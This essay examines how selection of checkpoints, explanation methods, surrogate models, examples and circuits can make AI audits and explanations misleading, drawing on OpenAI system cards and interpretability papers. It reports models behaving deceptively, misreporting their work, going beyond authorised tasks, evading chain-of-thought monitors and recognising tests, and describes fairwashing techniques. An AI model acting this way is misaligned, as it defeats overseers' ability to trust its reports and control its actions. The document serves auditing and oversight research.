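A system card is a report that a developer publishes about a model's testing and safeguards. To judge how much selection contributed to a pass, a reader would need to know which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the developer tested, how many candidates came before it, whether test results influenced training, and whether any interpretability work gave unfavourable or empty results.

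OpenAI's system cards are vague about which checkpoint each result comes from. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) labels its results with product names such as "gpt-5.6-sol". For older models, it uses "recent snapshots", whose scores may differ from those in earlier cards. Its comparisons with GPT-5.5 therefore use a recent version of that model, which may not be the version that outside evaluators examined at launch.

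OpenAI has since been more specific in at least one case. *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, quotes OpenAI's risk assessment of the chat version of GPT-6.2, which identifies the version as that of 23 November. Six days earlier, OpenAI had published a card for two other GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol. When several versions appear under one name in a week, a date helps auditors check that they are querying the model OpenAI assessed.

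The number of rejected candidates is harder to find. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", meaning that a model has to pass before employees can use it, but gives no figure for how many models the process has blocked. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), models now need a safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move to public release. Each review is a good safeguard, but a candidate can drop out at either one without anyone outside the company knowing. OpenAI says its public collection of cards, *Deployment safety*, covers how deployed models perform, so a candidate that fails before release falls outside its stated scope.

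OpenAI is much more open about using test results to change its models and safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it reproduced reported jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), added mitigations and tested again. For GPT-6 Astra, it checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer worked, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI saw the models' resistance to jailbreaks decline and then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests.

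A responsible developer should do all this, but it affects what the final scores mean. Passing a test on known jailbreaks shows that OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence about undiscovered ones, and the new rounds of attacks are more informative about those. A reader would learn most from the results of the first new round, before OpenAI changed anything in response.

Training for a tested behaviour doesn't always raise the score. OpenAI used cautious prompts to stop earlier models from overwriting users' files, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid doing so instead. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 at avoiding overwrites, below GPT-5.5's 0.88, and OpenAI published the decline.

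The GPT-5.6 card also contains a smaller selection problem, which OpenAI discloses. OpenAI compared predicted rates of disallowed content between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 at a 10% significance level, without correcting for the number of categories. It found two significant changes, either of which could be a false positive: a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% and a fall in disallowed mental-health responses from 0.03% to 0.02%. Using a lenient threshold is a cautious way to check for increases in harm, but it also makes apparent improvements easier to find.

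The cards offer little to assess on interpretability. The GPT-5.6 card's table of contents has no heading for interpretability findings, though it has several for the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. OpenAI's unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra also concern the chain of thought. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information there, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

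OpenAI published these unfavorable findings about a model it was releasing that day, so it clearly doesn't publish only favorable ones. But the findings cover only the candidate it released, so readers can't learn from them how rejected candidates did on the same tests.

Other developers may disclose more. In June 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT-5.6* that Anthropic's cards contain a lot that OpenAI's lack, including fuller work on alignment. This judgement concerns breadth, and a long card can still omit failed candidates.

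### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare example of a failed candidate that the public knows about. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, the company said it had shelved the release because the model didn't meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

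The model had improved in another respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes progress on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult. It also describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority. If training for persistence caused the problem, fixing one fault in the candidate made another worse. An audit that tested only for laziness would have shown an improvement.

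OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test of the same kind of behaviour, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI had built this test after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. The two tests used different situations, so both results can be right, and a score of 0% on one of them doesn't mean that the model stays within its authority in general.

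The shelving gives outsiders one reason to trust OpenAI's later passes less and another to trust them more. It is evidence that OpenAI's training process can produce a flagship model with serious faults, which should lower an auditor's confidence in the next one. In the worked example, a single known failure raises the chance of a flaw from 17% to 43%. But the example treats the audit's error rates as known, and in practice outsiders have to guess them. A company that gives up a planned release shows that its tests can detect a fault and that it will sometimes act on the result, which outsiders couldn't learn from an audit that had never failed anything.

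OpenAI didn't discard GPT-6.1 Astra completely. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company planned to keep the base and give it more reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired behaviour) for future GPT-6 models. Headlines differed on whether OpenAI had paused or cancelled the release. Moon (2026), for example, is titled *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's standards.

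A model trained further from this base would be a modified version of a failed candidate, so the calculation for independent candidates wouldn't apply to it. Further training might remove the faults or make them harder to detect with the tests that found them.

OpenAI released two smaller GPT-6.1 models, Sol on 29 September and Terra on 26 October, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The September reports came too early to settle whether OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra.

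According to the passages of the GPT-6.2 card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the misreporting that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which could make an audit miss more flaws if the model behaves better under test than in use.

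OpenAI made these comparisons with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model it had released, so they don't show whether the misreporting is better or worse than in GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved. To find out, an auditor would need GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests, along with some tests that OpenAI hadn't used while developing that model's successor.

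## Choosing among explanations of one model

A developer who trained only one model has no rejected candidates to leave out, but still chooses an explanation method, its settings and often a random seed, then which examples to show and how to judge which explanation is better. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) separates the question of which method to trust for one model from whether explanations stay the same across models that make the same predictions.

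### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. Let F be the set of models the provider considered, M the set of explanation methods, and u a utility function that scores how good an explanation is. For an applicant x, the candidates are all the explanations that these methods give for these models:

E(x) = { m(f, x) for every f in F and m in M }

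The provider ranks the candidates by u, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it ranks below first under the provider's true specification. A randomized method counts as a separate method for each random seed.

Their loan example has one model and one applicant, a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. The model turns her down, but would have approved any of five altered versions of her application:

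| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | €25,000 | F | Temporary | 30 | | |
| e1 | €28,000 | M | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | F | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | F | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | M | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | M | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

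If the lender prefers the explanation that changes the fewest features, e1 ranks first, and e1 changes the applicant's gender. A lender who would rather not mention gender could report e2 or e3, but each changes three features, so reporting either would be cherry-picking.

Now suppose the lender tells an auditor that it ranks explanations by distance. It scales income and age so that the lowest value in the table is 0 and the highest is 1, and counts a change of gender or job type as 1. Then it squares the changes, adds them up and takes the square root:

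- e1: √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044
- e3: √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025

This ranks e3 first, which does not change gender. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out the criterion it really used and discloses one that favors the explanation it wanted. Both criteria are respectable. A lender that had committed to distance beforehand could properly have reported e3, and an outsider who sees only e3 and the distance rule can't tell the two lenders apart.

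The margin is so small that other ordinary choices would also change the result. Adding the scaled changes without squaring them gives 1.3 for both e1 and e3, so the choice between them would depend on the tie-breaking rule. If the lender scaled by its whole pool of applicants, with incomes spanning €200,000 and ages spanning 50 years, €3,000 would count for less than one year of age, and e1 would again be the closest.

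The definition doesn't depend on intent. A lender who runs a method with ten seeds and reports the first result has cherry-picked if another seed gave a better one, even if nobody looked at the other results. The definition also assumes that the specification is sound and that the provider fixed it before seeing any explanations. Without that assumption, a lender whose true rule was "never mention gender" would always report its top-ranked explanation, and so would never count as cherry-picking. The definition can therefore identify a lender who breaks a reasonable rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule is reasonable.

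### Seeds, settings and methods

Hinns and colleagues used DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, to measure how much the random seed matters. In its random mode, DiCE replaces the value of one of a person's features with a value from someone else in the training data. If no such swap changes the decision, it tries two features, then three, and stops at the first success. Hinns and colleagues ran it on US census records with a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000.

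Some DiCE runs could change any feature, and others could change only non-sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 pairs of runs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average across the same 500 people, even though it had fewer features to choose from. Because DiCE stops at the first success, ruling out some features can prevent unnecessary changes to them. An explanation that avoids sensitive features may therefore look no worse than one from an unrestricted search.

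Half of these pairs used models trained with different seeds, so they didn't hold the model fixed. However, changing the seed for generating counterfactuals caused more variation than changing the training seed. Switching between DiCE's search methods caused more variation than changing seeds within the random method, so a developer required to use a method without randomness could still choose among methods.

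An explanation can depend as much on the settings used to produce it as on the random seed. To calculate SHAP values, a developer needs a rule for filling in features that are treated as unknown. *GRANITE* (2026) compares two such rules. Marginal masking uses values from the whole population, while conditional masking uses values that are typical given the known features. When features are correlated, the two rules can give different explanations of the same model.

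The earlier lender example, in which income and neighbourhood have a correlation of 0.95, shows how large the difference can be. Both inputs are in standard deviations from the average, and we assume that a person's expected income is 0.95 times their neighbourhood figure, and vice versa. For an applicant who is 2 above average on both, a model that uses only income predicts 2, compared with an average prediction of 0.

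Under marginal masking, learning the neighbourhood never changes the prediction, so income gets all 2 points. Under conditional masking, learning the neighbourhood first raises the expected income, and so the expected prediction, to 1.9. Learning it second adds nothing. The average is 0.95, so the neighbourhood gets almost half of the credit in a model that doesn't use it. The same calculation for a model that uses only the neighbourhood gives the mirror image:

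| Input the model uses | Masking | SHAP value of income | SHAP value of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income only | Marginal | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Income only | Conditional | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Neighbourhood only | Marginal | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Neighbourhood only | Conditional | 0.95 | 1.05 |

A lender whose model relies entirely on the neighbourhood can nearly halve the neighbourhood's score in an explanation by changing the masking method. The lender could defend moving away from marginal masking because it tests the model on people who hardly exist, such as someone with a very high income in the poorest district.

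Switching to another method gives even more explanations to choose from. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

### Fairwashing with surrogate models

Researchers face a similar choice among surrogate models, because many simple models can imitate a complex one about equally well. They measure how well a surrogate imitates the model by its fidelity, the share of cases in which the two make the same decision. Surrogates with the same fidelity can differ in how fair they make the model look.

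Suppose a model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that differs only in approving 25 fewer men and 25 more women disagrees with the model on 50 of the 1,000 applicants, so its fidelity is 95%, but its gap is 10 points. A surrogate that approves 250 of each has no gap and can still have a fidelity of 90%. When the two groups are the same size, a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a share d of cases can understate the gap by as much as 2d.

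*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing" for giving people the false impression that a model respects ethical values, and showed that a surrogate model could create that impression.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far the effect can go. They trained four kinds of complex model on each of four datasets, then fitted simple surrogates to the models' decisions while limiting how unfair the surrogates could be. They used four measures of unfairness, one of which is the gap in positive decisions between two groups. The last column below gives the fidelity of logistic regression surrogates that were less than half as unfair as the models they explained:

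| Dataset | Groups compared | Gap in the models' positive decisions | Fidelity of the fairer surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women and men | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Bank marketing | Ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | African-American and Caucasian | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit-card default | Women and men | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

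These results aren't equally worrying. The gap in the credit-card data is only 2 or 3 points, so halving it hides very little. The gap in COMPAS is much larger, but there the surrogate may disagree with the model on nearly a fifth of cases. An auditor who rejected the misleading surrogate for its 81% fidelity would also have to reject surrogates fitted without any limit on unfairness, whose fidelity was only slightly higher.

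Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring how much fairwashing is possible. For a given level of fidelity, they find the range of unfairness among all the surrogates that reach it. If even the fairest of these is about as unfair as the model, a developer can't use a surrogate of that kind to make the model look better. If the range extends close to zero unfairness, the fairness of any one surrogate is weak evidence about the model. They tried fidelity levels from 70% to 98% and found a wider range for Adult Income than for COMPAS. This is the same idea as reporting the range of a feature's importance across near-equivalent models, but applied to explanations of one model.

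The misleading surrogates also had similar fidelity and apparent fairness for people whose decisions had not been used to fit them. On Adult Income, a surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other kinds of model. So a developer could update the model and keep the old explanation, and a fidelity check might not reveal a problem.

An auditor who can query the model and knows each applicant's group can measure these gaps without a surrogate, by comparing approval rates directly. People who see only the published explanation are more likely to be misled. This can also happen by accident, since an analyst might fit five decision trees of similar fidelity and publish the shortest, which happens to leave out gender.

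### Successful examples in genomics

Genomics is a useful field for checking explanations because biologists already know some of the answers. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short, characteristic stretches of DNA, and researchers train models to predict whether a protein will bind to a given sequence. An explanation of a correct prediction should highlight the binding site, and the UniBind database records where many of these sites are.

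Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed how researchers in the field report explanations. They used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers, and one of the three checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 98% of the results. In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on judging whether the output made sense, and under 3% tested it in the laboratory. Most papers presented one to three successful examples, typically without reporting how many others the researchers had examined. Readers therefore can't rule out that the researchers selected the examples, though the omission doesn't prove that they did.

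Zhou and colleagues then applied five explanation methods to three models, for five transcription factors. Across all models and proteins, the highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, and the lowest was slightly below zero. They also compared the 20 positions that each method ranked highest. For each pair of methods, they divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The pair with the most overlap averaged 0.494.

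Zhou and colleagues conclude that methods agree on fewer than half of the most important positions, which overstates the disagreement. The best pair of methods agreed on roughly 13 of their top 20 positions, and the other pairs agreed on fewer. Two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions in total, so their overlap is 13 divided by 27, or 0.48.

To compare the explanations with the known binding sites, Zhou and colleagues took the stretch of DNA that each method rated most important and measured how much of it overlapped with the site. The results for one of the three models, Nucleotide Transformer v3, depended heavily on the protein:

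- For CTCF, which has a long and distinctive site, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method.
- For GATA1 and MAX, medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, although Zhou and colleagues had included MAX as an easy case.
- For SP1 and TBP, the overlap was close to zero in the vast majority of sequences.

Even a method that usually fails can supply enough successes for a paper. The dataset has 1,808 sequences with a known SP1 site. If a method found the site in only 5% of them, a researcher would still have about 90 good examples from which to choose the three needed. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two LIME explanations. In one, the most important positions match the binding site exactly, and in the other they lie entirely outside it. Zhou and colleagues report that for most of the proteins, failures like the second are far more common.

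Some of the failures may come from the model rather than the explanation methods. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, so a model could predict binding from the overall mix of letters without locating the site. An explanation that highlighted the surrounding region would then be faithful to the model but wrong about the biology. Zhou and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by masking the highest-ranked positions and checking whether the prediction fell. For SP1 and TBP it hardly changed, whichever method had ranked the positions. But if a prediction stays nearly the same even when most of the sequence is masked, no ranking could pass this test, and the result is better evidence about the model than about the explanations.

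Despite these doubts about why the explanations missed the binding sites, the case against showing only successes still holds. A reader who saw three good SP1 examples would believe that the model had learned where SP1 binds. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three different kinds of method, reporting results for all test cases and explaining how any examples were chosen. The first recommendation helps only if researchers publish the results of all three methods, because otherwise they have three times as many explanations to choose from.

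### Whether selection changes people's trust

Selected explanations matter in practice only if they change what people believe. *How do I fool you?* (2019) tested this with 41 domain experts. Each saw either a model itself or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Experts who saw the model generally didn't trust it, but two of the explanations led people to trust it. Their trust seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in what they saw, even though they had been warned that the explanations weren't causal. Only about ten people saw each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

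In *Caution to the Exemplars*, Leemann, Rong and colleagues varied the examples rather than the explanation. Their study had 320 participants and used one tabular and one image dataset. Some participants saw explanations of ambiguous cases, where human raters disagreed about the correct label, and others saw explanations of cases where the raters agreed.

The choice of examples could affect trust substantially, though not always in the developer's favor. Unambiguous examples increased people's trust in plausible explanations but lowered their trust in highly implausible ones by making the problem easier to spot. The effect also depended on whether people were looking at tables or images.

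A developer whose explanations look sensible would therefore gain from showing clear-cut cases, and might choose them innocently because they are easier to follow. But an explanation can look sensible without being faithful. The study probably understates what a determined developer could achieve, because Leemann and colleagues selected examples for clarity. The genomics examples are successes by definition, so readers would never see the kind of implausible explanation that the study found to lower trust.

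### When disagreement is harmless

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement between explanations is not necessarily a problem, because many methods calculate different quantities and "it would be strange if they agreed". Before researchers report a real disagreement, the paper recommends checking that the methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, treat missing features in the same way, and start from the same baseline. It also recommends estimating how much of the difference is approximation error by comparing each method with a longer, more precise run. If the rankings still differ, the disagreement is substantive.

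Some of the disagreement in the genomics study wouldn't pass these checks. One of the five methods, the Categorical Jacobian, measures how changing one position in a sequence affects the model's predictions at the other positions. The other four measure each position's effect on the binding prediction. The study's lowest correlation, −0.021, was between the Categorical Jacobian and one of these four, so it is little evidence about whether either method is reliable.

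Philosophers of science make a broader version of this argument, called explanatory pluralism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) argues that explanations can coexist without conflict if they serve different goals or simplify in different ways. They conflict only when they share both the goal and the kind of simplification, which can also happen with circuits. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) extends the point to faithfulness. Calling an explanation faithful can mean that the model's computation runs through the parts it names, or that removing those parts lowers the model's score. These are different claims, and the purpose of the explanation determines which one matters.

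This argument is right about the two kinds of masking. Marginal masking shows which inputs the lender's formula uses, and conditional masking shows what each input indicates about the likely prediction. If the lender reports both and labels them clearly, the disagreement is harmless and even informative. It is also harmless if every reasonable method supports the conclusion the auditor needs, for example that the neighbourhood matters a great deal.

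Choosing which figure to report becomes harmful when the lender has already seen the results. Where the law forbids using the neighbourhood, a lender who reports only the conditional figure of 1.05 omits the marginal figure of 2.00, which would have shown the violation.

Selection can also mislead when the explanations don't disagree, as with e1 and e3 in the loan example. Even e1 wouldn't prove that the applicant's gender made the difference, because it also raises her income by €3,000. An auditor with query access to the model can settle this by submitting her application with the higher income and her gender unchanged. If the model still refuses her, gender was decisive at that income, whichever explanation the lender ranked first.

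## Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers test a circuit by intervening on the network itself, but several circuits in the same network can pass the same test. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that each give every correct answer on a standard name-completion task, although their overlap is only 4.1%. If each had 100 connections, they would share about eight. Much circuit research nevertheless assumes, often implicitly, that each behaviour has one mechanism or nearly one.

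### Two routes to an explanation

A mechanistic explanation includes the algorithm a network computes and the location in the network of each step. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* distinguishes two ways of finding them. Researchers can find a circuit and then work out what its components do ("where-then-what"), or they can propose an algorithm and then search the network for parts that might carry out its steps ("what-then-where").

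Researchers who start with a circuit usually judge it by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full model's:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and model agree) / (all inputs tested)

Researchers who start with an algorithm use interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Suppose a network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A researcher proposes that the network checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then outputs 1 if both conditions are true. She thinks a certain neuron holds the result of the first check.

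To check, she runs the network on a source input, (1, 0), and copies that neuron's activation into a run on a base input, (0, 0). In the algorithm, this swap changes "at least one" from false to true, while "not both" stays true, so the output should become 1. If the network also outputs 1, the pair counts as a match.

IIA = matching pairs / all pairs of base and source inputs

XOR has four possible inputs and therefore 16 pairs, so 12 matches would give an IIA of 75%. An IIA of 100% means every swap has the effect the algorithm predicts.

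### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the researchers used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it with zero error. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from algorithms, trying only two candidates, and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA, including mappings for both.

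These totals probably exaggerate the number of importantly different explanations. Adding a component that makes no difference to a circuit with zero error leaves the error at zero, so some of the 85 are probably enlarged versions of others. Some of the algorithms are also very similar. In another network of the same size, the researchers tried 56 formulas for XOR and found that four fitted. One was "not both, and at least one", and another was "not (both or neither)", which fitted the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped.

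The test eliminated the other 52 formulas, but it left a more serious ambiguity about location, because either of two neurons could hold the value of "at least one". Someone who monitored only one of them would have no evidence from the IIA score that it was the right one.

The number of explanations grew rapidly with network width. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first route. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found no valid explanation. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the researchers searched only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

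The researchers trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then didn't change significantly. A network with more tasks may have less spare capacity for alternative circuits. Language models perform a huge number of tasks, but they also have far more capacity, and we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

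Other changes to training had mixed effects. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. They couldn't list all its circuits, so they searched only its last layers, which were about the size of the XOR network, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could be joined to any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

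This suggests that more realistic data doesn't remove the problem. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the part they searched was still tiny.

### Twelve neurons in a language model

A researcher can test every subset of a small group of neurons, though nobody can search all of a language model's circuits. Yavuz (2026) did this in a single-author preprint, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, after a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had removed 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B, which changed the model's answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 when Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

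Yavuz asked how many neurons such an effect needs and whether different neurons could produce it. The 32-billion-parameter model was too large for the available hardware, so Yavuz used four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them.

The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter most when set to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin, the difference between its scores for the right and wrong answers, by 27%. Zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected group passed the random-neuron control.

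Then Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, while their typical size was 2.53. The neurons apparently supply a near-constant signal that the model needs for questions in this format, and setting them to zero removes it. This can stop the model from answering correctly even if the neurons don't store the answer, and there was no sign that they held anything specific to Paris.

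The random-neuron control couldn't reveal this. Yavuz had chosen the 12 neurons because zeroing them seemed to have a large effect, so we would expect a larger effect than from zeroing a random group, whether or not the 12 had anything to do with capitals. The comparison shows that the neurons affect the answer, but not what information they contain.

The other three models answered questions that require an intermediate step. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz copied activations from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into 12 selected neurons. The answer counted as "flipped" if the model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar".

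| Model | Questions tested | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | Fewest neurons that flip the *Lion King* answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The neurons selected for one question had much less effect on other questions, so these groups were more specific than the one for capitals. But copying activations from an unrelated question still removed about 85–92% of the margin, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer.

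The counts of separate subsets are less certain than the rest. Yavuz calculated them from the margin and didn't check that the models would write the other answer. The four small subsets that Yavuz did check, for the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, all had two neurons in common. Yavuz also counted ties as flips at first, and excluding them reduced the figure for Qwen3-1.7B from 4 in 10 to 3 in 10.

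Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. This finding is exploratory, because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B. It is also to be expected, because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so a small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome and leaves more for a second subset.

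### Underspecification and overdetermination

A researcher might find several circuits for one behaviour for two reasons. The explanation may be underspecified, meaning that the evidence fits several accounts of the network, or the behaviour may be overdetermined, meaning that the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce it. More evidence can resolve underspecification, but in an overdetermined case it will only confirm that all the mechanisms are there.

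Suppose a developer says a loan model refuses applicants through a circuit that responds to income, but an auditor suspects another circuit that responds to gender. If every low-income applicant in the test data is a woman, either circuit might account for all the refusals, so the explanation is underspecified. Testing the model on low-income men and high-income women can help the auditor distinguish between the two explanations.

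But the model might contain both circuits, and either might be enough to cause a refusal. The developer could then truthfully show that the income circuit reproduces every refusal in the test data when everything else is disabled, without mentioning the gender circuit. To find the gender circuit, the auditor would have to disable the income circuit and check whether the model still refuses some of the women.

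Language models seem to contain redundant mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites research on Llama-2 7B that found interchangeable pathways writing the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Yavuz cites earlier work on backup attention heads, which take over when researchers disable the main ones. Backup heads can make an important component look irrelevant, because disabling it barely changes the output.

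Yavuz's own results aren't a clear case of overdetermination. Two separate groups of neurons can each flip an answer, but the effect builds up gradually as more neurons are included. This looks more like many neurons making small contributions, where any large enough group can flip the answer, than like two independent mechanisms.

### How prompts, settings and metrics select a circuit

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers choose a set of prompts, estimate how much each connection matters on each prompt, combine the estimates and keep the highest-scoring connections. Each of these steps involves choices that can change the circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured by how much. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks:

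- indirect object identification, which means ending a sentence with the right name, such as "Anna" after "Anna and Tom met for lunch, and Tom passed the salt to"
- making a verb agree with its subject
- Greater-Than, which means giving a later year than the one in the prompt

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 samples of prompts from each original dataset, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The index averaged 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score would share about 72% of their connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8.

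The average was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). The averages aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb prompts.

They also kept the data fixed and changed the method. The table gives six of the seven circuits they found for Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model. EAP is a fast way to estimate each connection's importance, and EAP-IG refines it. The numbers of shared connections are calculated from the published circuit sizes and Jaccard indices.

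| Method | Connections in the circuit | Shared with the 28-connection circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs, replacing activations with averages | 28 | 28 | 0.19 |
| EAP-IG on inputs, using activations from altered prompts | 16 | 16 | 0.20 |
| EAP | 23 | 15 | 0.20 |
| Average of the gradients on original and altered prompts | 16 | 13 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 17 | 4 | 0.20 |
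| EAP-IG on inputs, taking the median score instead of the sum | 10 | 3 | 0.20 |

A developer could report any of these circuits and truthfully say that none of the others had a noticeably lower error. They might be able to choose a method that left out an embarrassing connection. An auditor couldn't detect this from circuit error, but could reasonably object that all six circuits disagree with the model on about a fifth of the inputs.

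The Greater-Than circuits are better evidence that methods disagree than the circuits for indirect object identification, although the latter look even less stable. One pair of indirect object identification circuits shared only one connection, but those circuits had errors of 0.69 or more and failed to reproduce most of the model's answers, so it isn't surprising that they differ.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. Some of the variation comes from small samples and approximate scores, and better methods could reduce it. When they calculated the importance of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, it still varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. When they used EAP to approximate it, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

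Sometimes circuits differ because the model handles different prompts in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other variant. Each circuit may be accurate for the prompts it was found on, but it would be a mistake to present it as the circuit for the whole task. A developer who chose the prompts could make that mistake deliberately or by accident.

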